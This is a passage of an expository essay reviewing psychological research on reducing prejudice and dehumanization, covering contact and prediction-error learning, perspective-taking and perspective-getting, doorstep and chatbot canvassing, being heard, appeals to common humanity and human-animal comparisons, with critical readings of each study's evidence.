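These trials measure the effects of contact but not how it produces them. One possible explanation, drawn from research on learning, is that people change their expectations when events surprise them. Someone who expects little from an out-group member and then receives help would change their expectations more than someone who already expected the help.

In its simplest form, known as the Rescorla-Wagner model, the learning rule is

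δ = r - V

new V = V + α × δ

Here V is how good an outcome the person expects, r is how good the outcome actually is, and δ is the *prediction error*, the gap between the two. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap the person corrects each time.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let 1 stand for receiving help and 0 for a refusal, and let α be 0.3. A man expects little of a stranger from an out-group (V = 0.2) and more of one from his own group (V = 0.7). If the out-group stranger helps him, the prediction error is 1 - 0.2 = 0.8, and his expectation rises to

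0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44.

The same help from the in-group stranger produces an error of only 0.3 and raises his expectation from 0.7 to 0.79. A second act of help from the out-group stranger raises his expectation from 0.44 to about 0.61, a smaller increase than the first. Under this rule, help from an out-group changes expectations more than help from one's own group, and the earliest experiences change them most.

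In *How learning shapes the empathic brain*, Hein, Engelmann and colleagues (2016) tested this account on 38 Swiss men in a brain scanner. Each man expected painful shocks, but another person could give up five Swiss francs to spare him. For 20 of the men, the helper had a typical Balkan name, which marked him as a member of a minority that many Swiss people regard as a problem. For the other 18, he had a Swiss name. In both groups the helper paid in 15 of 20 rounds, and after each round the participant rated how he felt about the helper.

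Before and after these rounds, the researchers scanned the men while they watched one Swiss and one Balkan person receive painful shocks. At first, the left anterior insula, a region that responds to other people's pain, was more active when the Swiss person suffered. Its response to Balkan people's pain increased after the men received help from a Balkan stranger, but not after help from a Swiss stranger. The people in pain were different each time and none was the helper, so the effect extended beyond the person who had helped.

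To test whether surprise was responsible, the researchers calculated each man's prediction errors with a modified version of the learning rule, using his first impression of the other person as his starting expectation. Activity in the right anterior insula followed these errors, and men with a stronger error signal later showed a larger increase in their response to out-group pain. A mediation analysis suggested that the signal led to this increase by making the men feel more positive toward the helper.

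The first five rounds predicted the change best. Hein and colleagues report that these rounds explained 62.5% of the variance in the change, but their test statistic implies about 39%, so .625 appears to be the correlation. The estimate is rough either way, with 20 men.

The account also fits the aid experiments by Davies and colleagues, because only help from the out-group would be very surprising. People infrahumanized an out-group less after reading that it had helped them, but not after reading that their own side had given the help.

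Hein and colleagues measured a brain response, though, not generosity or a belief about anyone's humanity. Men with a stronger insula response to in-group pain did describe themselves as more empathic, but the correlation was modest (.39). *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition*, a meta-analysis of brain scans, also links the usual stronger empathy for in-group members to a different region, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is part of the network involved in mentalizing. The insula result may therefore concern how people react to pain more than how readily they think about an out-group member's mind.

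The learning rule also doesn't explain how a changed expectation about one person extends to their group, which is where the football and cricket leagues fell short. If the man learns only that this stranger is kind, he has no reason to feel more for the next one. In the scanner, the participant knew little about the helper beyond a Balkan name, so he had almost nothing except the group to connect the surprising kindness with. Mousa's players knew their teammates as individuals. This difference might explain why the effect spread more easily in the scanner, though no one has tested it.

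People can also learn empathy by watching others. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, had women watch videos of people receiving painful shocks. Each woman predicted how bad another viewer would report feeling, saw that viewer's rating, and then rated how bad she felt herself. The women didn't know that the researchers had set the other viewer's ratings either consistently above or consistently below each woman's own earlier ratings.

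In the main experiment, with 52 women, those who saw strong reactions became more empathic and those who saw weak reactions became less empathic. Both changes persisted when the women watched new people in pain and no longer saw anyone else's ratings. The learning rule described how the women updated their predictions, and their own empathy changed with the accumulated prediction errors. Women who saw strong reactions became willing to spend 26 minutes helping the person in pain, up from 21, while willingness to help did not change significantly among those who saw weak reactions.

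Zhou and colleagues varied how viewers reacted but not which group the person in pain belonged to, so the experiment does not show that people learn empathy for an out-group this way. But it suggests how extended contact could work. A woman who expects a friend to shrug at an immigrant's misfortune, but sees the friend wince, may come to feel more empathy herself. She could just as easily learn indifference from a friend who shrugs.

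### Negative contact and the "ironic" effect

The learning rule also applies to bad encounters. With the invented numbers above, a refusal lowers a man's expectation from 0.7 to 0.49 if he thought well of the stranger, but only from 0.2 to 0.14 if he already expected little. Bad meetings should therefore do the most damage among people with favourable views, and good meetings should help most among people with unfavourable views.

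The second half of that prediction has weak support. *Intergroup Contact is Reliably Associated with Reduced Prejudice* (Van Assche, Swart and colleagues, 2023) combined 34 studies with 63,945 respondents in 19 countries. More contact was correlated with more favourable attitudes among people who felt threatened by the other group (.19) and those who did not (.18), and among people who perceived a lot of discrimination against themselves or their group (.23) and those who perceived little (.20). Contact may therefore improve hostile people's attitudes too, but these are only correlations, and people who feel threatened by a group but have friends in it may be unusual in other ways.

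Even well-run contact can have unwanted effects. In Lebanon, Mousa and co-workers assigned Lebanese and Syrian adolescents to mixed or separate classes in a 12-week support programme. Two weeks after it ended, those from mixed classes were less prejudiced but 5 percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The lower attendance came from the Lebanese, the dominant group, who may have felt they had already had enough contact.

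At youth camps in West Bengal, boys whose teams had more members of the other religion became less willing to play with a stranger of that religion (by 0.22 standard deviations). This drop was mainly among Hindu boys. Yet campers of both religions had better relations with the other group than boys who stayed at home. Lectures on an inclusive idea of the nation seem to have contributed to this, so the camps did not work mainly by exposing boys to more members of the other religion.

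The apparent effect of contact also depends on what it is compared with. In Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren offered young men a 16-week computer course in either mixed or single-religion classes. Men from the single-religion classes later favoured their own group more in a money game than men who took no course. Part of the apparent benefit of mixed classes may therefore come from avoiding the effects of separate ones. However, Lowe found no general harm from in-group contact across the five experiments that could test for it.

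Another worry is that members of a disadvantaged group who get on well with members of an advantaged one may come to see discrimination as rare and lose interest in fighting it. Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, examined this in 98 studies with 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. People with more contact perceived slightly less injustice (a correlation of -.07) and gave slightly less support to policies meant to help their group (-.07). They also took part in slightly less collective action, such as protests (-.06), though this last result is compatible with no relationship.

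These correlations are tiny. A correlation of -.07 means that contact accounts for about half of one percent of the differences between people in how much injustice they see. The link with perceived injustice was stronger (-.13) in studies of direct, pleasant contact among adults, the kind that programmes try to create. But 126 of the 140 samples were surveyed only once, so we can't tell from this research whether contact changed anyone's views.

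Another plausible explanation is that people with few friendly contacts notice more injustice simply because members of the advantaged group have treated them worse. People with more friendly contact tend to have less hostile contact, and those with more hostile contact tend to perceive more injustice and protest more. When Reimer and Sengupta held hostile contact constant in the studies that measured both kinds, friendly contact had no relationship with collective action (.00) or policy support (.03), and only a weak and uncertain one with perceived injustice (-.05).

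## Does it help to take another person's perspective?

A person can practise perspective-taking alone, whereas contact requires members of two groups to meet, in person or by video call, and someone to organize the meeting. Someone who has never met a refugee can imagine being one, and many conflict-resolution programmes include an exercise of this kind.

Such programmes may also use perspective-getting, in which participants hear from the other person directly, or have participants describe their own troubles to a member of the other group, who listens. Bruneau and Saxe (2012) call this second method *perspective-giving* in *The power of being heard*. Participants get new information about the other person by hearing from them, but not by imagining their perspective. Being heard mainly teaches participants how the other side treats people like them. There is little reason to expect all three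 methods to have the same effect.

### Imagining a day in someone's life

In the best-known laboratory test of perspective-taking, published in 2000, Adam Galinsky and Gordon Moskowitz had students write about a typical day in the life of an elderly man in a photograph. Students told to imagine being the man relied less on stereotypes of old people than students who received no such instruction. In another experiment, perspective-taking improved ratings of an out-group that the researchers had created arbitrarily. Andrew Todd and colleagues extended the method to race in 2011. Across five experiments, participants who took the perspective of a black man later showed more positive automatic reactions to black people, on tests that leave little time to choose a polite answer.

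Bruneau and Saxe list many perspective-taking exercises that researchers have tried, such as spending a day following someone who uses a wheelchair, or listening to recordings of homeless people, women with AIDS and convicted murderers. Each can improve attitudes toward the group. But listeners also learn something about the speaker from a recording, so those experiments combine the effect of imagining another person's perspective with the effect of hearing about that person.

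Galinsky and Moskowitz proposed that perspective-taking works through overlap between the self and the other. Someone who asks herself what she would do in an elderly man's place thinks about herself and comes to associate some of those thoughts with him. Because most people think fairly well of themselves, this improves her view of him and perhaps of other old people. In line with this, perspective-takers described the elderly with more of the traits they had used to describe themselves.

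Taking another person's perspective could counter dehumanization, since people who attribute their own thoughts to someone might also attribute their hopes and regrets to that person. But both teams measured stereotyping, liking and automatic reactions, not how much mind participants attributed to others. Their experiments show that perspective-taking can reduce prejudice, but its effect on mind attribution remains unknown.

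People who imagine another person's perspective may also project their own thoughts onto that person and be wrong. *Perspective mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining someone's perspective makes people better at judging what that person thinks or feels. Participants tried to read emotions from faces and postures, tell fake smiles from genuine ones, catch liars, and predict their spouses' preferences. Perspective-taking did not consistently improve their accuracy, although most people in a preliminary survey had expected it to help. If anything, it made participants slightly less accurate, while sometimes making them more confident.

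Perspective-taking made people less likely to assume that others shared their views, but their guesses were no more accurate. This seems to conflict with the idea of overlap, which implies that perspective-takers see more of themselves in others. Perhaps people assume someone is like them when they have only a photograph, but correct for their own views when they have to predict a specific answer. In the last experiment, people who could talk to the other person became more accurate, but those who only imagined that person's perspective did not.

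*Through a Looking Glass, Darkly*, a later review of research on how people understand other minds, also recommends asking people directly as the most widely effective method. It adds that people trying to understand someone seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works.

People can see someone as human without guessing that person's thoughts correctly. A commuter who wrongly imagines that a homeless man is thinking about his daughter has still recognized that he has a mind. But if she is confident in her guess and uses it to decide what he needs, she may not help him much.

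Taking another person's perspective can also backfire when it makes people feel accused. Bruneau and Saxe describe a 2009 experiment in which Jacquie Vorauer and Stacey Sasaki showed white Canadians a documentary about the hardships of a Native Canadian woman. Among viewers who expected Native Canadians to blame them, those who took her perspective held on to their stereotypes and became less willing to meet a Native Canadian person.

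### Ten minutes on the doorstep

The most thorough tests of hearing another person's story come from political campaigning. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported a trial of ten-minute doorstep conversations in South Florida. Canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to connect it with the experiences of transgender people. This is *analogic perspective-taking*, in which people recall a similar experience of their own.

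The researchers randomly assigned 1,825 registered voters to this conversation or to an unrelated one, and 501 answered the door. According to *Post-treatment problems* (2025), a methodological paper that uses the trial as an example, the treated voters were still more tolerant of transgender people three months later and more supportive of a law against discrimination.

The conversation included stories, arguments and basic facts about transgender people, so the trial could not identify which of them worked. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, separated the effects of some of them in three larger experiments. They worked with seven community organizations that had no experience with this kind of canvassing, and 230 canvassers reached 6,869 voters.

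The first experiment, in Tennessee and California in 2018, was about unauthorized immigrants. Canvassers first asked for the voter's opinion. They then told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked the voter about a time when someone had shown them "compassion when [they] really needed it". They didn't criticize hostile remarks. Finally, they corrected common misconceptions, argued for more welcoming policies and asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

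A second group of voters had the same conversation without the stories. A third had a one-minute chat about something else, such as housing, so the researchers could compare only the voters who opened the door in each group. Including people who were never home, and so couldn't be persuaded on the doorstep, would have hidden any effect.

The table shows effects on a combined index of prejudice and policy opinions, averaged over all follow-up surveys. The fourth column includes voters who opened the door and then declined to talk. The last column gives the estimated effect on those who continued long enough to give their opinion. The numbers of voters include the comparison groups.

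| Conversation | Voters reached | Last survey | d, everyone reached | d, those who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, first trial | 501 | 3 months | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants, with stories | 2,374 | about 4.5 months | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigrants, without stories | same experiment | about 4.5 months | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, personal stories and a video | 1,858 | 1 month | 0.08 | 0.10 |
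| Transgender people, video story only | same experiment | 1 month | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, personal stories by phone | 2,637 | 1 month | 0.04 | 0.08 |

These effects are small. With a d of 0.08, a randomly chosen treated voter would have a more favourable score than a randomly chosen untreated voter about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the conversation did nothing. In the immigration experiment, voters strongly supported 33% of the welcoming policies on the survey after hearing and telling stories, and 29% after the unrelated chat. Still, 0.08 is also Lowe's average for contact programmes, many of which take weeks, while these voters had talked to a stranger for about eleven minutes.

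The effect on prejudice alone was 0.07 after one week and after a month, then 0.05 at the last survey, just short of statistical significance. Only 58% of the voters whom canvassers had reached answered that survey, though the researchers found no sign that drop-out differed between groups. Donald Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants during the same months, so opinions changed despite strong opposing messages.

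Removing the stories also shortened the conversation from eleven minutes to five, and the extra time might have mattered. Kalla and Broockman reply that adding five minutes of argument would have introduced a new difference, and that longer conversations worked no better in their second experiment. The stories and the patient listening were also tested together, so their effects can't be separated. *Listen for a change?* notes that surprisingly few studies test whether listening helps to persuade people, and that earlier research paid too little attention to reasons it might not.

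In the second experiment, some canvassers showed voters a video on a phone instead of exchanging personal stories. In it, a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager tried to force her into the men's toilet and other customers stepped in. The video alone worked about as well as the video combined with personal stories, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference. The conversations could therefore work without voters recalling a similar experience of their own or meeting the person in the story. The effects also lasted after the researchers showed everyone an opposing advertisement halfway through the follow-up surveys.

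### Is the instruction to imagine necessary?

Kalla and Broockman compared hearing with imagining more directly in 2023. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic describe the work in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) as a survey experiment and three field experiments in which volunteers talked to voters about unauthorized immigrants, at the door or by phone. Some voters only heard about the discrimination that immigrants face. Others were then also asked to imagine how they would feel in the same situation. Hearing alone durably reduced prejudice, by as much as hearing and imagining combined. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) sums up this research by calling perspective-getting its most important rhetorical mechanism.

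The result shows that the instruction to imagine is unnecessary, but imagining may still play a part. Someone who hears how police stopped an immigrant on his way to work may picture the scene without being told to.

Kalla and Broockman also tried to find out why the stories worked. In their experiments, hearing a story changed several things that might reduce prejudice, including empathy, the sense of overlap with the group, and how far people saw the group as a single unit. The last might matter for dehumanization, because Morewedge proposed that people see less mind in someone they view as part of a cohesive group.

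Blackwell and colleagues show that such results cannot establish a mechanism. Suppose a story makes half of its listeners more empathic and the other half less prejudiced. On average, the story raises empathy and lowers prejudice, yet nobody has become less prejudiced through empathy. Finding no average effect on empathy would not rule it out as the mechanism either, because the story could raise empathy in some people and lower it in others. Researchers could rule it out only by assuming that this does not happen, an assumption they rarely state and cannot prove.

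A chatbot can also deliver this kind of conversation. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with a language model about immigration or about smartphones. People who talked about immigration became less prejudiced (d = 0.12) and more favourable to policies that help immigrants (d = 0.14). Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale.

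Attitudes changed most in conversations where the model asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the model then told a specific immigrant's story. Purely factual exchanges did not predict change. The researchers didn't randomize the content of the conversations, so participants who admitted their inexperience may have been more open-minded to begin with. But the pattern agrees with the doorstep experiments, and the model was telling someone else's story, as the canvassers with the video did.

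Facts may still be useful for other purposes. *When Hearts Meet Minds*, by Adida, Lo and colleagues, reports three studies on refugee inclusion with nearly 15,000 Americans, which found that information and perspective-getting affected different outcomes.

None of this research measured dehumanization. The canvassing experiments measured prejudice with questions such as whether people would mind living near undocumented immigrants. Kalla and Broockman also say that future work should test behaviour. *Taming Toxic Talk* comes closer to testing it with an experiment in which chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online. Those people were willing to talk, and careful design could get them to reflect on themselves, but the evidence on whether this reduces toxic content was mixed.

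### Being heard

In most of these experiments, a member of the more powerful group learns about the less powerful one. Conflict-resolution programmes usually ask both sides to learn about each other. Bruneau and Saxe suspected that this approach suits the stronger side better, because people with little power already spend more time working out what powerful people think and may feel that nobody listens to them.

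Their first experiment took place in Phoenix, Arizona, six months after the state passed a controversial immigration law. The researchers told 47 white Americans and 76 Mexican immigrants that they were testing online translation. Each participant saw a member of the other group on silent video and chatted with them by text. This partner secretly worked for the researchers. Some participants wrote about the hardest problems facing their own group, and the partner sent back a summary. Others summarized the partner's account of the hardest problems facing the partner's group, using their own words and giving no opinion.

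The summarizing task that Bruneau and Saxe call perspective-taking was closer to perspective-getting, because participants received the other side's account and had to restate it. It also resembles the task in Kalla and Broockman's 2023 work, where people summarized a story after reading it.

The second experiment involved 59 Israelis in Tel Aviv and 65 Palestinians in Ramallah, six months after an Israeli invasion of Gaza. It added a control group whose members read an essay from the other side and wrote one of their own, which nobody answered. The table shows the average change on a 100-point scale that combined general attitudes, warmth, empathy and beliefs about how biased the other group was. In the second experiment, the scale also included questions about trust.

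| Participants | Summarized the other side's problems | Were heard | Exchanged no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | +6.8 | +2.9 | not tested |
| Mexican immigrants | -4.2 | +1.5 (not significant) | not tested |
| Israelis | +5.6 | +2.9 (not significant) | +3.4 (not significant) |
| Palestinians | +1.5 (not significant) | +8.2 | -0.05 (not significant) |

The Palestinian result is the most persuasive. Palestinians who were heard had just described checkpoints, and in some cases the killing of a relative, to an Israeli who summarized their words without agreeing, yet their attitudes toward Israelis still improved. Those in the control group wrote at least as much on the same subject, but their attitudes did not change. Among those who were heard, attitudes improved more in people who thought their partner had summarized them well (a correlation of .45), while the partner's likeability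 made no significant difference. Bruneau and Saxe suggest that being heard makes people feel fairly treated, which may lead to trust.

The researchers also acknowledge that the control group had no live partner. The benefit could therefore come from dealing with a polite Israeli, whatever he wrote back. To test this, a new study could ask Palestinians to write to an Israeli who does not reply, or to a listener from neither group.

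It is less certain that listening helps the stronger side. Israelis improved by similar amounts in all three conditions, with no significant differences between them. White Americans gained significantly more from summarizing than from being heard, but in the researchers' data those who summarized happened by chance to start lower, at about 53 points compared with about 66. People who start lower have more room to rise, and an unusually low score tends to rise on a second test anyway.

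The Mexican immigrants' warmth toward white Americans fell by 11 points, which suggests that programmes that treat both sides alike can worsen one side's attitudes. This may be because the task made the immigrants, a large majority of whom were undocumented, restate the troubles of a more powerful group. Another possible reason is that many of them had little schooling and needed help with reading and writing.

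No significant effect remained among Israelis or Palestinians a week later. Bruneau and Saxe didn't measure perceived humanness, but one question in Arizona was similar, asking whether the average member of the other group forms opinions by carefully considering the facts. White Americans' agreement rose by about 12 points, whether they had summarized or been heard. A single question answered by some two dozen people per group is weak evidence, but questions like it would be a good way to test whether dialogue makes the other side seem more rational.

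In *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*, Moin (2025) reports signs of attitude change when people with opposing views practised listening to each other. The design was only "semi-causal", so the study is weak evidence that listening itself caused the change.

### Viewers who were already hostile

Most campaigns reach people through films and photographs rather than conversation. Joshua Gubler and colleagues tested such material in 2012 and 2015, and concluded in a 2022 paper that it works least well on the people it most needs to reach. Their first experiment drew about 5,800 responses from white residents of a conservative western state. Participants watched a documentary clip that humanized a Latino immigrant family, a factual clip about the growth of immigration, or both, while a control group watched a film about traffic.

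Viewers with little initial antipathy toward immigrants responded to the family with more empathy, while hostile viewers responded less. Neither the clip about the family nor the combination changed average support for policies that would harm immigrants. Gubler told KUER (2022), a public radio station in Utah, that the messages' failure to change hearts and minds had surprised him.

The researchers' explanation is *dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A man who wants to deport a family and then watches the children do their homework feels both sympathy and discomfort, and the discomfort may keep the sympathy from changing his politics. In a second experiment with about 2,200 people, they compared messages about legal and illegal immigrants. The "illegal" version increased discomfort only slightly more among hostile participants.

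Prochazka, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Replication of Changing Hearts and Minds?* and confirmed that antipathy weakened the clip's effect on empathy, but judged the difference too small to matter in practice. Sympathetic viewers report much more empathy than hostile ones, but in the second experiment they did so whichever message they saw. This gap is therefore a poor guide to how differently the message affected the two groups.

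Their mediation analysis of the first experiment also split the near-zero effect on attitudes in two, with the clip improving attitudes toward immigrants through empathy and worsening them by some other route. That is compatible with dissonance, but, as in most mediation analyses, the researchers did not randomize the mediator, here viewers' empathy, so its causal role is uncertain. Gubler and colleagues also excluded 1,610 people who reported trouble with the video, which, like uneven drop-out, may have left the groups no longer comparable.

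Unlike the canvassing trials, this experiment included a measure of infrahumanization. Participants rated how likely immigrants were to feel admiration and love. The clip, which was made to humanize a family, had what Prochazka and colleagues call a very small effect on these ratings, the only ones about inner lives. The effect was no longer significant in a fuller model that allowed it to vary with antipathy, but the coefficient in that model describes only viewers with no antipathy, so it does not rule out an average effect. Both emotions are also pleasant, so liking could have influenced the ratings. In a later tournament of interventions, videos meant to evoke empathy also failed.

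Other evidence suggests that hostile people can change their views. The conversations about immigrants persuaded Republicans as well as independents. Israelis and Palestinians who started with worse opinions improved more, though again they had more room to improve. The video about the transgender woman also worked, but canvassers discussed it with voters without judging them. Nobody has compared the same film with and without such a conversation, so differences in subject, audience or survey could also explain why Gubler's documentary had different results.

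Hearing the other side's views does not always help either. Bruneau and Saxe describe research by Elizabeth Levy Paluck on a radio soap opera in the Democratic Republic of Congo that portrayed conciliation between ethnic groups. The soap opera's benefits disappeared when listeners also heard a talk show that aired the other sides' views.

### Perspective-taking between rivals

In 2006 Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman studied groups that had to divide limited resources. People who were led to consider the other members' perspectives said that a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but they then took more than people who were not.

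The two results are consistent if taking another person's perspective leads people to two conclusions. For example, the manager of a fishing company that shares a dwindling stock with three others might think about the other companies' needs and accept that a quarter of the catch is her fair share. She might then think about what their managers will do, expect them to overfish, and send out more boats before the fish are gone. Epley and his co-workers call this response *reactive egoism*. The effect was weaker when people were cooperating.

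Jason Pierce and colleagues found in 2013 that, in competitive settings, people who took the other side's perspective were more willing to use underhand negotiating tactics, deceive a partner and cheat on a word puzzle. The researchers think that perspective-taking amplifies the existing relationship, so competitors who imagine each other's schemes try to strike first.

In these experiments the perspective-takers thought about their rivals' plans and intentions, and treated them worse because of it. Thinking more about another person's mind therefore doesn't protect that person when the perceiver expects them to be selfish. The perspective-takers were also guessing what their rivals thought. Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, warns that imagining the other side's view during a conflict can drive the two sides further apart, and recommends asking and listening instead. Asking would at least correct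 a manager who wrongly expects her competitors to overfish, provided they tell her the truth.

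## Does appealing to common humanity help?

If perspective-taking amplifies whatever relationship people already have, it might do less harm once rivals think of themselves as one group. The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed this idea into the *common in-group identity model*. The model relies on people's tendency to favour members of their own groups. When people in two groups begin to see themselves as one larger group, a shift that psychologists call *recategorization*, they extend this favouritism to one another. After two hospitals merge, for example, a nurse may cover shifts for colleagues she used to complain about.

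*Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories* (Carmona, Guerra and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two forms the new group can take. People may stop thinking about the old groups altogether, or they may see them as two groups on the same team (a *dual identity*). Earlier research found less prejudice and more helping with both forms.

In theory, recategorization should preserve the bonus people give their own side and extend it to the other side. The personal sentences in the experiments by Lee and colleagues partly removed that bonus.

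Unlike a nation or a university, humanity is a larger group that includes everyone, and dehumanization denies people membership in it. But Gordon Allport asked in 1954 whether humanity could be an in-group at all. One reason for doubt is that people represent a group by a *prototype*, a loose set of features that its members share and that set them apart from other groups. Since there is no other group of people to compare humanity with, the obvious contrast is with animals or machines. Someone who thinks of humans as "not animals" will probably think of reason, morality and self-control, which are among the traits people may deny to an out-group.

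People don't seem to need a rival to see humanity as a group, though. Carmona and colleagues showed 74 people a two-minute presentation about identifying with "humans" and then asked how far humans qualify as a group. Their average rating was 5.57 out of 7. Other participants saw the same presentation about "citizens of the world" or "daughters and sons" and rated those categories 4.81 and 5.00 on average. These ratings don't show whether people feel any loyalty to humanity.

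### Reminding people that they are human

In their 2012 experiment with extra labels, Albarello and Rubini used a short questionnaire to remind some participants of shared humanity. Before rating a black person, these participants said how far they agreed with four statements, such as "I identify with all human beings". One group received the reminder after reading only that the person was black, so this condition tested the reminder without the extra labels. However, the main result is for the labels and reminder combined, so it does not show how much the reminder achieves by itself.

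The later experiment by Albarello and colleagues with white Italian students is more informative because two of its groups differed only in the reminder. Both groups read the longer description of the young black man. The 25 students who only read it rated him 4.73 out of 7 on average for secondary emotions, and the 26 who also answered the four reminder questions rated him 5.67 (d ≈ 1.4). Agreement that ten human rights applied to him was 5.93 without the reminder and 6.55 with it (d ≈ 0.8).

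Answering four questions is unlikely to change anyone's view of a minority that much. A student who has just agreed that he is like all human beings, whatever their ethnic or religious differences, would contradict himself by then denying a member of that minority a human right. The ratings may partly reflect a wish to be consistent.

A second study, with 59 students, compared the bare label "Black" with the labels and reminder combined. Secondary emotions rose from 4.26 to 5.06, about half the rise the same combination produced in the first study (4.04 to 5.67). The students did not see the man as more similar to themselves after the reminder, so personal similarity does not appear to explain the effect. *Reducing dehumanisation outcomes* (Albarello and Rubini, 2011), an earlier conference paper, had reported that similarity helped explain it.

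Carmona and colleagues tested whether the presentation about "humans" affected how people would help migrants. Their 224 participants, from 36 countries, chose solutions to ten everyday problems, such as a migrant's need for a medical appointment. They could recommend making the appointment for the migrant, which leaves the migrant dependent on help, or explaining how to make one. Among participants who recommended help, those in the "humans" group chose to explain 81% of the time, compared with 78% in the "daughters and sons" group and 74% in the "citizens of the world" group. The groups did not differ significantly in these choices or in their general attitudes toward the two kinds of help.

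The presentation may have failed at the model's first step, getting people to see migrants and nationals as one group. Participants who saw the "humans" version agreed slightly more that they were one group (5.78, compared with 5.19 for "daughters and sons"), but this difference was not significant either. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a two-minute presentation is weak than of what happens when people do recategorize. The researchers also excluded 143 people who failed checks, including questions about the presentation, and this exclusion may have made the groups less comparable.

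Thinking about God may work in a similar way for religious people. Prati and colleagues describe research in which American Christians and Israeli Jews dehumanized a religious out-group less when they thought about God's view of it than when they thought about their own. For believers who think God cares about everyone, God is an authority outside both groups who cares about both.

### Whose traits count as human?

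A shared category can also give people a new way to look down on each other. *In-group projection* is the assumption that a larger group resembles one's own part of it. For example, someone from a city where people talk freely to strangers may think this is simply human, and so see people from a more reserved culture as fellow humans who are a little lacking in humanity.

Carmona and colleagues cite studies in which citizens of a high-income country considered themselves more typical of the world's population than citizens of poorer countries. The more strongly they held this view, the less inclined they were to act against global inequality. Infrahumanization could also be a form of projection, if people base their idea of what is human on the people they know best.

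In their first study, Carmona and colleagues tested whether people see their own nation as more typically human than migrants. The 168 participants, from 25 countries, each wrote down three traits typical of their nation and three typical of migrants, then rated how well all six applied to humans. The projection score is the average rating of the national traits minus the average rating of the migrant traits, so a positive score favors the participant's own nation. The average score was -0.09, not significantly different from zero. When participants rated the traits for "citizens of the world" instead, the average was -0.62, so they saw migrants as the more typical world citizens.

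The second study also found no projection onto "humans" with a simpler measure. That is mildly reassuring, but both measures could miss a subtle bias, because almost any trait applies to some humans, and people asked outright whether migrants are typical humans can easily see which answer is polite.

### Raising animals instead

Costello and Hodson (2010), in *Exploring the roots of dehumanization*, approached the problem through people's views of animals. Calling immigrants animals is degrading only if animals are seen as inferior, so the comparison should be less degrading if people think more highly of animals.

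In one study, people who saw animals and humans as relatively similar attributed more human emotions and traits to immigrants and liked them more. The same researchers then randomly assigned Canadians to read one of four editorials, which argued that animals are similar to humans, that humans are similar to animals, that animals are inferior, or that humans are superior. Those who read that animals are similar to humans attributed more uniquely human traits and emotions to immigrants than the other three groups did, even among highly prejudiced people. The editorial that likened humans to animals worked no better than the two that stressed the differences between them.

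Given this result, an appeal to common humanity that praises humans for rising above the animals may reinforce the hierarchy that makes animal comparisons so insulting. Costello and Hodson's mediation analysis also suggested that people first saw immigrants as more human and then became more likely to think of immigrants and Canadians as "we". This order differs from the one in the common in-group identity model.

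#### Why the direction might matter

It seems odd that "animals are like humans" and "humans are like animals" should have different effects. Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, explain it with a theory of similarity that Amos Tversky published in 1977. In a simplified form, the similarity of a subject to the thing it is compared with is

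similarity = shared features - a × (features only the subject has) - b × (features only the other thing has)

where the weight a is larger than b, because people pay more attention to what is distinctive about the subject. People know more about humans than about other animals, so humans have more distinctive features. With invented numbers, suppose people think of 10 shared features, 8 that only humans have and 2 that only animals have, and let a = 1 and b = 0.5. Comparing animals with humans gives

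10 - 1 × 2 - 0.5 × 8 = 4

and comparing humans with animals gives

10 - 1 × 8 - 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The facts are the same, but the animals seem closer in the first comparison.

*Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization* (Costello, 2012) adds that likening humans to animals may remind people of their "animal nature" and so lead them to excuse prejudice as natural. This would explain why the editorial that likened humans to animals did not help immigrants, even though it also described the two as similar.

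Bastian and colleagues tested whether the direction in which people compare humans and animals affects their concern for animals. In the study, 36 Australian students wrote essays on how humans and animals are similar. Students who mainly described animals as human-like later marked about 20 of 26 animals as deserving moral concern, while those who described humans as animal-like marked about 14. The students chose the direction themselves, so those who wrote about human-like animals may have already cared more about animals.

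In the second study, the researchers therefore assigned students to read one of the two similarity editorials. The 26 who read that animals are like humans marked an average of 15.0 animals, compared with 10.1 among the 23 who read that humans are like animals. The first group also rated a cow or sheep as more capable of sensations such as pain (5.39 against 4.61 on a 7-point scale), but not as more capable of thinking or planning.

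The researchers removed two readers of the "humans are like animals" editorial because each had marked more than 23 animals. With those two included, the gap shrinks from 4.9 animals to less than 4, and by a rough calculation it is no longer statistically significant.

The editorials also differed in content, not just in the direction of the comparison. One described animals that make choices and understand abstract concepts, and the other described humans driven by hunger and lust. Readers of the first learned that animals have richer minds than they had thought, while readers of the second learned that humans are more instinctive. This difference could account for the result even if Tversky's theory is right about comparisons in general. A better test would list the same abilities in both texts and reverse only the comparison.

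#### Attempts to extend the finding

In their third study, Bastian and colleagues found that the "animals are like humans" framing also increased moral concern for marginalized groups of people. After Costello gave children a similar message, the children saw a narrower divide between humans and animals. That result confirms only the first step in the argument, that the message narrows the perceived divide. Costello and Hodson were also involved in all this work.

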